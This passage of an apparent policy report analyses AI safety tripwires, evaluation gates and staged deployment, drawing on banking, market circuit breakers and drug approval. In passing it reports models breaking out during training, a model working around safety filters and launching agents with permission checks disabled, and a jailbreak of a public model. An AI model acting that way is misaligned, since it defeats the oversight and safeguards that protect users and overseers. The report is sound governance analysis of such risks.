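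If the July models did cross the threshold, Anthropic took 118 days to determine that they had. In that time, capability would grow about twofold if it doubled every four months and almost fourfold if it doubled every two. The determination did not start a countdown to a pause. Anthropic wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further. A fixed response should already have been under way by then, and some of it may have been, since Anthropic had planned parts of the work in advance.

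A tripwire set at doubled overall progress may also fire too late. Cotra roughly estimates that researchers today would have to work ten times as fast before overall progress doubled. Progress comes from growing compute as well as better methods, so methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and under a simple model in which labour and compute matter equally, the required speedup in labour is the square of that, or about four to nine times. Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which brings the estimate to ten. The estimate is very uncertain, but it suggests that research would change long before the tripwire fired. A tripwire on researchers' speed, set below tenfold, would fire earlier, although companies measure that speed badly.

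Anthropic's wording partly compensates, because the company can count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed. This lets the tripwire trigger sooner and also makes it harder to check. Outsiders can examine past results, but Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment.

### Rewriting the thresholds

Anthropic has published the reasons for most of its revisions. The first version of its policy, from 2023, required it to test models at least every three months and keep a sixfold buffer in effective compute between tested models and a dangerous level. A year later, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the buffer. It extended the interval to six months, arguing that the short one had led to rushed work, and dropped the figure for the buffer because the science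 could not support one. It also turned a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a checkpoint for more testing, because it no longer thought the capability required stronger safeguards at the level first chosen.

In May 2025, eight days before applying its security standard to Claude Opus 4, the company narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It said the few employees able to steal a model hardly changed the risk of misuse by the public. That is plausible, but the timing made it look as if the company had changed the standard to fit the security it already had.

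Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Version 3.0 made the largest change, replacing this commitment with the separation between company plans and industry recommendations. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

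Anthropic then redefined the research threshold twice. In version 3.0, the threshold was compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic specified that it meant progress in overall capability. In July it added that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if it was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. It admitted that this "has proven difficult to operationalize", but four months later it declared the threshold met.

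OpenAI also changed its framework. The original version allowed the release only of models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. The 2025 version dropped persuasion as a tracked category, leaving it to other policies, and allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later.

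Mowshowitz expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, any leading laboratory will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. The same laboratory would probably act on an obviously risky model that had not technically crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz would still like companies to honour thresholds when a crossing seems not to count. GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company will not keep.

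Several of these revisions fixed real defects, and a company that could never correct a badly worded threshold would soon have useless ones. But a company learns most about a threshold's defects just as its models approach it, when it also has the most to gain from moving it. One partial remedy would be to apply new wording only to models whose training has not begun. Another would be to publish each result under both the old and new wording, so that readers could see whether the change had altered the outcome.

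### Choosing the level

A tripwire with a lower threshold catches more dangerous models but also flags more harmless ones. The best threshold depends on how bad it is to miss a dangerous model compared with flagging a harmless one.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Stopping a safe model costs $1 billion in delay, and failing to stop a dangerous one causes $50 billion in damage. A justified stop costs nothing in this simplified example. The company can set its tripwire at a test score of 40, 60 or 80. At 60, the test misses 10% of dangerous models and stops 15% of safe ones, so the expected cost in billions is

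0.05 × 0.10 × 50 + 0.95 × 0.15 × 1 = 0.39

The table gives the same calculation for all three levels, and for damage ten times smaller or larger.

| Tripwire at | Dangerous models missed | Safe models stopped | Expected cost if a miss costs $5 billion | $50 billion | $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1% | 50% | $0.48 billion | $0.50 billion | $0.73 billion |
| 60 | 10% | 15% | $0.17 billion | $0.39 billion | $2.64 billion |
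| 80 | 40% | 2% | $0.12 billion | $1.02 billion | $10.02 billion |

If a miss does $50 billion of damage, the best level is 60. But the company pays for every false alarm itself, while most of the damage from a miss falls on other people. If the company bears only $5 billion of that damage, it saves money by choosing 80, which costs society more than two and a half times as much as 60. This is a good reason for someone outside the company to have a say in the level, even if the company's staff know more about the test.

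The best level also falls as danger becomes more likely. If the chance that the model is dangerous rises from 5% to 20%, the expected cost at a level of 60 climbs to $1.12 billion, while at 40 it stays at $0.50 billion. A company should therefore make its tripwires easier to trigger as its models approach the dangerous range. Several of the revisions described above had the opposite effect.

A tripwire can also have two stages. Suppose a score of 40 leads only to a second test, which costs $50 million, clears 80% of the safe models and catches 95% of the dangerous ones. The expected cost falls to $0.27 billion, lower than with any single threshold. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and Anthropic's checkpoint work on this principle. However, the second test delays the response, so the company may need to restrict the model while it waits for the result.

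### Prompt corrective action

Congress introduced the banking tripwire in 1991, after regulators in the savings and loan crisis had let insolvent institutions stay open and run up further losses. Under "prompt corrective action", the response becomes stricter as a bank's capital falls. An undercapitalised bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, usually within 45 days, and faces limits on its growth. The 90-day period begins when capital falls to 2%.

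More than 300 American banks failed from 2008 to 2010, which severely tested prompt corrective action. *Bank Regulation* (Government Accountability Office, 2011) found that the system had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund. Every bank that entered the process because of low capital and then failed caused the fund a loss. As a share of the banks' assets, these losses were comparable to those from failed banks that had never entered the process.

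The main reason was that capital is a lagging indicator. A bank's capital falls when it writes down bad loans, often long after making them and after other signs of trouble have appeared. By the time the ratio crossed a threshold, it was often too late to save much of the bank. The office recommended that regulators consider adding an earlier trigger. It did not recommend abolishing the system, which still gave regulators a backstop and an orderly way to close banks.

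A regulator under pressure can also help a firm avoid crossing a threshold. In May 2008, the parent company of IndyMac, a large California mortgage lender, gave it $18 million. The Treasury Department's inspector general later found that IndyMac's regulator had let it record the money as if it had arrived by the end of March. This kept the bank "well capitalised" on paper, but it failed in July.

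The same lag exists in AI. Capability trends in finished models reflect research done months earlier, much as a bank's capital reflects old lending, so a research tripwire also needs an earlier indicator. IndyMac's case shows that outside supervision does not guarantee that thresholds stay fixed, since the supervisor may also want to avoid a crisis. Other parts of the banking record apply less well to AI. Bank regulators have legal power to close a bank and can learn from hundreds of failures. A bank can also rebuild its capital, whereas an AI company can hardly undo a capability.

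### Stock-market circuit breakers

Circuit breakers halt trading when share prices fall too far in a day. They act automatically and with little delay at a publicly known level, so they are closer to an engineer's idea of a tripwire than anything in AI. But people who see a threshold coming may act in ways that bring it on sooner. Traders who fear being unable to sell once trading halts may sell beforehand and push prices down faster, which economists call the magnet effect.

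China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index hit both levels on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January, when the market was open for less than half an hour. Each time, it reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the system that night, citing a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so push prices towards the threshold.

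In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7%, stops again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. As the pandemic spread in March 2020, trading halted at the 7% threshold on four days. The index did not reach the 13% threshold, although it ended 16 March down 12%. An industry working group later concluded that the halts had worked as intended and calmed the market.

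The comparison is suggestive, but the two markets differed in much besides their rules. Chinese investors were also worried about a falling currency and the end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. More careful studies examine limits on individual shares. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) found that prices in Taiwan accelerated towards the upper limit, with weaker evidence for the lower one. *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Abad and Pascual, 2007) found no such rush in Spain, where reaching a limit led to a short auction. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) showed in a theoretical model that a market-wide halt can make prices more volatile as they approach the threshold. A visible threshold can therefore speed the rush towards it, but does not always, and the effect probably depends on what happens when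 the threshold is reached.

Nobody has comparable evidence for AI. A company near its own threshold has little reason to rush across it, and more reason to test late or gently to appear below it. A common limit that froze every company's training could recreate the magnet effect, because each company would want to finish its largest run before the freeze. Keeping the limit secret would reduce the rush, but then outsiders could not tell whether anyone had honoured it. The contrast between Spain and Taiwan suggests that a short review of fixed length would probably provoke less evasion than an open-ended stop.

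The spacing of the levels also matters. After China's first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points triggered the second, compared with six under the American levels. If each new AI model is three times as capable as the last, two tripwires less than a factor of three apart may both fire on the same model. The company would then have to carry out the stronger response before learning anything from the weaker one.

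## Evaluation gates before training, internal use and release

An evaluation gate stops work at a fixed point until the company has run specified tests and someone has decided to proceed, whereas a tripwire lets work continue until an alarm stops it. If the tests take two months, a company at a gate has to wait that long, when it could have kept developing under a tripwire. A gate stops only the activity it covers, so a model waiting for release may already be in daily use inside the company.

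### Three places for a gate

| Gate | Evidence available | What it can still prevent | What it comes too late for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Forecasts from earlier models, planned compute, reviews of the training tasks | Accidents during training, theft of the model, and all later harm | Nothing, but the forecast may be wrong |
| Before internal use | Tests of early versions | Damage to the company's own systems, and unsafe use of the model to build its successor | Accidents during training |
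| Before release | Tests of the nearly finished model, and staff experience with it | Misuse by customers and the public | Anything that has already happened inside the company |

A gate before training can prevent the most, but it relies on the weakest evidence because there is no model to test yet. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry body's report on its members' practices, discusses using early indicators and planned increases in model size to decide which training runs need closer evaluation.

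A company can also add gates within training. A gate before internal use or release would not have stopped OpenAI's agents in 2026, because they broke out during training and security tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. These are simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Most have since reopened with a new monitoring program, but some stay closed until a person has reviewed them.

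### What a release gate misses

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, and some never to be released. An internally deployed system may have fewer safeguards than a public one and more access to valuable resources, including the research that produces the next model.

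They worry most about two scenarios. An AI system that secretly pursues its own goals could gain access and resources unnoticed while helping to automate AI research. Or the company could use its systems to accumulate power that governments and the public cannot see. In either case, the harm could be well under way before a release test began.

A release gate would have missed Model 2, which Anthropic had not released. Mythos 5.2 reached a release gate, but late. METR (2026) recorded its observations of the model on 23 September, 47 days before the release on 9 November. By its release, the model had helped Anthropic's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

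Internal use also supplies some of the evidence for release. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic says that its staff's daily experience with the model was the most important reason for concluding that it could not replace the company's researchers. During the same period, monitoring caught the model working around safety filters and, very rarely, starting other agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and Anthropic found that the model was trying to finish its users' tasks. Still, the company learned of the behaviour by exposing its own systems to it. A gate before internal use could reduce that exposure by first giving access to a few users with limited permissions.

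Stix and colleagues recommend testing for hidden goals before internal use, restricting access to people who need it, and setting up a board to oversee these decisions. They also recommend that companies write a system card before internal use and share it with cleared staff and government agencies. There are precedents in other industries, where rules on dangerous pathogens and new chemicals already apply before anything goes on sale. At least one AI company, Anthropic, has a review process before internal deployment, which it described in its August risk report.

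### A decision about biological weapons

The best-documented gate decision of 2026 concerned Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September. The company had to judge whether the model had crossed CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-2 if it lets a well-resourced team develop a novel weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. The lower threshold, CB-1, concerns known weapons and people with basic technical training.

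Anthropic began with automated tests. The first three in the table relate to CB-1 and the last two to CB-2.

| Automated test | Score Anthropic considers notable | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long planning tasks in virology | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening by suppliers | All criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
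| Predicting and designing the function of RNA sequences | Better than 75% of 57 skilled people | Above this level |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | Better than a specialised protein model | Above this level |

The model exceeded the notable level on four of the five tests. Anthropic considers these tests necessary but not sufficient for a decision, and it gave more weight to what people could do with the model.

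Experts in biology and chemistry tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, then rated that help from 0 to 4. A 4 meant rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2, which meant the model saved them meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

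In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with someone skilled at using AI. The teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three did not. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

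This result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's conclusion, because CB-2 is about replacing scarce expertise. However, the specialists were not world leaders, and the teams only had to write a plan, not carry it out.

Anthropic used no formula to combine the results. It looked for weaknesses that would prevent the model from replacing a top specialist, and found four:

- it rarely produced new ideas;
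- it went along with weak plans and gave false reassurance about obstacles;
- it sometimes misrepresented published findings;
- it proposed experiments that ignored limits on staff or laboratory space.

Better prompting helped somewhat, but the model still lacked ideas, and Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic does not say in the system card's biology section whether the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approve the company's risk reports, also made this decision.

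Outsiders played a larger part in the assessment of automated research. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten working days, received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed a staff member. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

Anthropic held its biology judgement "with some uncertainty". Most testers used an earlier version of the model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were more pronounced in that version. The finished model may therefore be closer to the threshold than the tests suggested. Anthropic also acknowledged that even experts find it hard to get the most scientific help out of a model. As a precaution, it kept the expanded biology safeguards it had introduced for Mythos 5.

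Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion, largely by comparison with Mythos 5.1. The new model differed only modestly and still had several of the disqualifying weaknesses. Mythos 5.2 followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of a similar exercise in which no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

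Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but described the method as gathering data and then deciding by "vibes". He asked what higher number would have counted as crossing it. He expects some future model will bring a sudden change, or someone will find a way around the models' failings, and he doubts this method will detect either in advance.

His objection seems right. Anthropic's case depends on a few weaknesses persisting, and a new training method or a better tool could remove one of them between two rounds of tests. Comparing each model only with the previous one also risks missing gradual gains. If three successive models are each 20% more capable than the one before, each step looks modest, but the third model is 73% more capable than the starting point. Also comparing every new model with a fixed earlier one would reveal the total gain.

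### Two ways to argue for going ahead

A company at a gate can argue that its model lacks the dangerous capability, or that its safeguards are good enough even if the model has it. For the first argument, the Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of assessment:

- **Relative assessments** compare the model with an earlier one that the company has already judged safe. They are cheap and work well for models behind the frontier.
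- **Bottleneck assessments** test for a skill that attackers lack, such as laboratory technique. They show that the danger is low only if experts have identified the right bottleneck.
- **Threat simulations** have people attempt a safe imitation of the attack, with and without the model. They need fewer assumptions but many more participants and much more time.

All three depend on good elicitation, and on the model not refusing to answer.

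The second argument usually takes the form of a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written them. A safety case for an AI model has to identify who might cause harm and how, then show that safeguards cover each route to harm, withstand determined attack and remain switched on.

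Anthropic made both arguments for Mythos 5.1. It argued that the model lacked CB-2 capabilities. For CB-1, it assumed the model might be dangerous and relied on programs that screen conversations, restrictions on who may bypass them, rewards for people who report flaws, and security against theft. Anthropic judged the remaining risk low but "still not negligible".

The safety case needs evidence about the company's response to attacks as well as about the filter, because attackers who are blocked can try again. If a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, someone who makes a hundred independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the company closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5%, at least until the attacker opens another account.

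It also needs evidence that the filter is running on all the conversations it is meant to cover. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports the size of the eleven-month gap in filtering that Anthropic disclosed in August. The filter's test scores alone would not have revealed this problem, because even a perfect filter does nothing when it is off.

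Breaking the argument into separate claims makes such gaps easier to find. In its August report, Anthropic based its assessment of misaligned models on eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company has considered the right threats. A reviewer can challenge one claim and see which conclusions depend on it.

If a model lacks a dangerous capability, a thief who steals it does not gain that capability. Safeguards on the company's servers do not protect against theft, because the thief can run the model without them. As models improve, companies will find it harder to argue that their models lack dangerous capabilities, and will rely more on safeguards and on security for the weights.

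### What a passed test is worth

Suppose that 10% of the models arriving at a gate are dangerous. The test detects 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The test flags 80 of the dangerous models and 90 of the safe ones, so 20 dangerous models and 810 safe ones pass. The chance that a model is dangerous even though it passed is

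20 ÷ (20 + 810) = 2.4%

Of the 170 models that fail, 90 are safe, so 53% of failures are false alarms. But a failure raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 47%, which is a strong reason to investigate. Executives might still be tempted to ignore a test with so many false alarms.

Detection can fall as models learn to recognise tests or as testers become worse at bringing out what they can do.

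| Dangerous models detected | Chance of danger after a pass | Share of failures that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 49% |
| 80% | 2.4% | 53% |
| 60% | 4.7% | 60% |
| 40% | 6.9% | 69% |
| 10% | 10% | 90% |

In the last row, the test flags dangerous and safe models equally often, so a pass provides no information. As detection falls from 80% to 40%, the number of passes rises only from 830 to 870 per 1,000, so a company would have trouble noticing from its own results that the test had become worse.

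The risk also rises as models approach the dangerous range. If 30% of models are dangerous and the evaluation detects 80% of those, a model that passes still has an 8.7% risk of being dangerous. If detection has also fallen to 40%, the risk is 22%, nine times the original figure.

A second test of the same quality reduces the original 2.4% to about 0.5% if its errors are independent of the first test's, but it adds nothing if both tests miss the same models. This is a good reason to combine automated tests with human trials, as Anthropic does, and to give some of the testing to people who would choose different methods.

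Nobody knows what share of dangerous models current gates detect, because developers have no collection of known dangerous models to test them on. Developers could get a rough estimate by secretly training some models to hide an ability and checking how often testers find it.

### The record of drug approval

Drug companies have worked with gates for decades. In the United States, a company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before first giving a new drug to people, and the agency has 30 days to object. The company later needs permission to sell the drug. The first requirement resembles a gate before internal use, because it comes before the company's own trials in people.

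Phase 1 drug trials usually test safety and dosage in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 trials look for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 trials typically compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. In *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), the industry group BIO and its partners calculated how many drug programmes got through each stage.

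| Stage | Programmes that stop here | Left from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 48% | 520 |
| Phase 2 | 71% | 150 |
| Phase 3 | 42% | 87 |
| FDA review | 9% | 79 |

More than four in ten of the drugs that had looked promising in Phase 2 went no further than Phase 3, though companies dropped some of them for commercial reasons. Most of the evidence at AI companies' evaluation gates is more like Phase 2 evidence than Phase 3, because it comes from small groups of people and from tasks that stand in for the real danger.

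The successful drugs took an average of ten and a half years to go from Phase 1 to approval. A drug remains the same molecule throughout, so its early results still apply at the end. Anthropic made three decisions about CB-2 in ten weeks, each for a different model, and had little time for the equivalent of a Phase 3 trial on any of them.

Drug trials also show the value of fixing the criteria in advance. The American government opened a public trial registry in 2000, and leading medical journals began to require registration in 2005. Researchers who register a trial state beforehand which outcome will count as success, so they cannot switch unnoticed to a more flattering one. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, 2015) examined large, publicly funded trials of treatments for heart disease. It found a significant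 benefit in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, but in only 2 of the 25 published afterwards. Other changes may have contributed, but the drop suggests that many earlier successes depended on researchers choosing the outcome after the trial had started.

Before it starts testing, an AI company could likewise publish its tests, the version of the model it will use and the results that would count as crossing a threshold. That would answer Mowshowitz's question about the missing number. Anthropic already does this partly. When it found better ways to score the RNA test, it reported the new scores but kept applying its benchmarks to the original scores.

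Accelerated approval is the main exception to the usual order. Since 1992, the FDA has let companies sell some drugs for serious diseases based on an indirect measure, such as a shrinking tumour, on the condition that they later confirm that patients benefit. As a result, some patients get an effective drug years earlier. The leukaemia drug imatinib, for example, received accelerated approval in 2001 and full approval two years later.

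Many confirmatory trials have run late. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reported in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022) that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had incomplete trials. For 35 of these, at least one trial had passed its original completion date, in one case by nearly 12 years. From 2018 to 2021, public health insurance spent more than $18 billion on 18 of the drugs with overdue trials.

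*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Scheffer Cliff, 2024) followed 46 accelerated approvals for cancer treatments for more than five years. Completed trials had shown that patients lived longer or better for only 20 of them (43%). The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 to full approval, sometimes based on further indirect measures. Ten had left the market and seven were unresolved.

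Removing a drug can also be slow. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature birth. In 2019 a large trial found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. Once a product is on sale, its maker has less reason to hurry a trial that might end sales, and patients and doctors may resist losing it.

An AI company that releases a model before finishing a long trial takes on the same kind of obligation to finish it later, and its customers may depend on the model by the time the result arrives. In 2022 Congress let the FDA require drugmakers to have a confirmatory trial under way before it grants them accelerated approval. A gate for AI models could go further and make permission expire on a fixed date unless the developer has finished the missing test. Because companies replace their models quickly, the date would have to be weeks or a few months away.

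## Staged deployment and monitoring after release

In staged deployment, a company first releases a model to a small group, watches what happens, and then widens access, holds it steady or withdraws the model. The Frontier Model Forum lists the method among access controls, alongside identity checks and different levels of access for different users. In the feedback loop, real use is the sensor and the size of the next group is the actuator. Staged deployment can reveal harms that testers did not think of or that are too rare to appear in a test, but it does so by letting some harm happen.

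### How many uses reveal a harm

Suppose that a harm occurs once in *N* uses on average, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance that *n* uses pass without the harm is

(1 − 1/N)^n ≈ e^(−n/N)

For a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once, the chance of never seeing it has to fall to 5%. That happens when *n*/*N* equals ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the company needs about 3*N* uses. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

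A harm that occurs once in 100,000 uses has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 300,000 uses. A first group that uses the model 10,000 times has only a 9.5% chance of encountering it.

By the same rule, after *n* uses without a harm, the company can be 95% confident that the harm's rate is below 3/n. Ten thousand such uses rule out only harms more frequent than about one in 3,300. If the company then releases the model to the public and it gets 10 million uses a day, a harm just below that rate would happen about 3,000 times a day.

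The table shows the one-in-100,000 harm at three stages, each ten times larger than the last. The final column gives the figures if the company notices only one harm in ten.

| Stage | Uses in this stage | Harms expected | Chance of having seen one if the company notices every harm | Chance if it notices one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1% |
| Second | 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 10% |
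| Third | 1,000,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% | 67% |

The last column is probably more realistic for misuse. Someone who loses money to an AI-written fraud has no reason to tell the AI company, which may not know that its model played a part. The company can improve its monitoring instead of releasing the model to a larger group, since doubling the share of harms it notices halves the number of uses it needs.

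If a harm occurs once in every *N* uses, it will have happened three times on average by the time a company has observed 3*N* uses. That may be tolerable for a bad answer about tax, but not for an engineered pandemic. For the worst harms, the company has to watch for earlier signs, such as attempts that its filters block. If a thousand people try for every one who succeeds, detecting an attempt takes about a thousandth as many uses as detecting a success.

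The calculation also assumes that the first users behave like later ones. Companies usually start with people they trust, which limits the damage but also hides misuse. If nobody in the first group wants to attack a hospital, even a million uses will reveal little about such attacks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early users, to cover a wider range of uses. Under such a board, auditors would also have less reason to fear losing access for publishing unflattering results.

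### From GPT-2 to Mythos

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters followed in May, August and November.

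At each stage, OpenAI released a larger model to the public rather than giving more people access to the same one. The evidence from one stage therefore came from a weaker model than the one released next. OpenAI also could not take back any version that people had downloaded.

Between the stages of GPT-2's release, OpenAI monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation, and four research institutions studied the model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that people discussed misusing GPT-2, but that OpenAI found no direct misuse on public forums. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and those taking part seemed to have little technical skill.

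These findings influenced the next step by making OpenAI more confident about releasing the two largest versions. Other reasons for release included the model's useful applications and the fact that students had already published a similar one. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could hardly observe skilled groups such as government hackers. The lack of visible misuse was therefore reassuring mainly about amateurs.

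In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but said it could not release it publicly because hackers might use it to break into computer networks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026). Anthropic instead gave a preview to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). They joined Project Glasswing, in which defenders used the model to help secure important software.

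The next stage came on 9 June, when Anthropic released one model in two forms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the public version, Fable 5, passes queries on some topics to a weaker model. Anthropic made these safeguards strict, expecting them to catch some harmless requests, though they took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It released Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

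By the end of June, a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) had prompted the US government to impose export controls. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were available again by 1 July. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The company changed the model's safeguards within about three weeks, but this took government action as well as the company's own monitoring.

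The April stage was unlikely to reveal this weakness because the 150 organisations were using the model for defence and had little reason to attack filters designed for a later public version. If one user in 10,000 is able and willing to find such a jailbreak, then by the rule of three, a stage would need about 30,000 ordinary users to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A stage of that size between the April and June stages might have exposed the problem while fewer people had access.

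Restricted access also gave defenders time to repair software before attackers had similar tools, a separate benefit from learning about the model. OpenAI likewise hoped in 2019 that the public would use the delay to become more sceptical of what it read. A stage can succeed in giving people time to prepare even if it fails to reveal much about the model, and vice versa.

Anthropic later described its efforts to widen access in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. In November it paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

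### Economic models of gradual adoption

Economists have studied when it is worth adopting a risky technology slowly in order to learn about it. Their answers differ mainly because they assume different ways of learning.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to cause a disaster, with damage proportional to its capability, and some sectors may then be unable to switch back. Society learns only by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. A sector should switch once

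extra output now > μ × λ × η × lasting loss if the sector cannot switch back

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back.

In the paper's example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and η is one half. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8%. Adoption begins slowly, then accelerates, and reaches every sector after about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year.

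If it grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. By year 40, the formula puts the faster technology in about 30% of sectors and the slower one in about 78%. The faster technology should be adopted more slowly because it would do more damage to sectors that could not switch back, and delaying it sacrifices relatively little since most of its benefits lie far in the future.

This result reverses when the damage is small compared with what the technology produces. Faster growth then justifies faster adoption, though still in steps. Acemoglu and Lensman also say quicker adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse. Their figures illustrate the argument but don't provide a timetable for AI, because nobody knows the right values.

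Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a choice closer to staged deployment. A developer can release a model to everyone or test it on a limited group first, then release or withdraw it. The harm to other people grows with the number of users. The developer bears only part of that harm and is more optimistic about it than society. A test on *m* users produces useful information with probability

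(m/κ)^α

where κ is the number of users that guarantees an answer and α is less than 1. If α is 0.5, testing on 1% of κ gives a 10% chance of learning something, and testing on a quarter of κ gives a 50% chance.

When the expected harm is low compared with the benefits, the best policy is to release the model to everyone immediately. Otherwise, the developer should test it on a limited number of people first. Without regulation, the developer tests on too many people and sometimes releases a model that society would be better off without. A tax on the harm does not fully solve this, because an optimistic developer expects to pay little.

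Guerreiro and colleagues find that a regulator can do better by limiting the size of the test and then deciding whether to allow full release. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes. However, the model uses the regulator's own estimate of the risk to evaluate the outcome, so the policy could be badly wrong if that estimate is.

If nobody can reverse the first release, their case for testing disappears, and the regulator should allow only the models whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms. The case also depends on α being less than 1, which makes the first few users unusually informative. For a rare harm, the chance of observing it initially rises almost in proportion to the number of users, so the drawbacks of a small test may outweigh the value of what it reveals.

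Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that some harms appear only when people use a technology. Wider use makes these harms more likely to be discovered, so slower adoption also delays learning about them.

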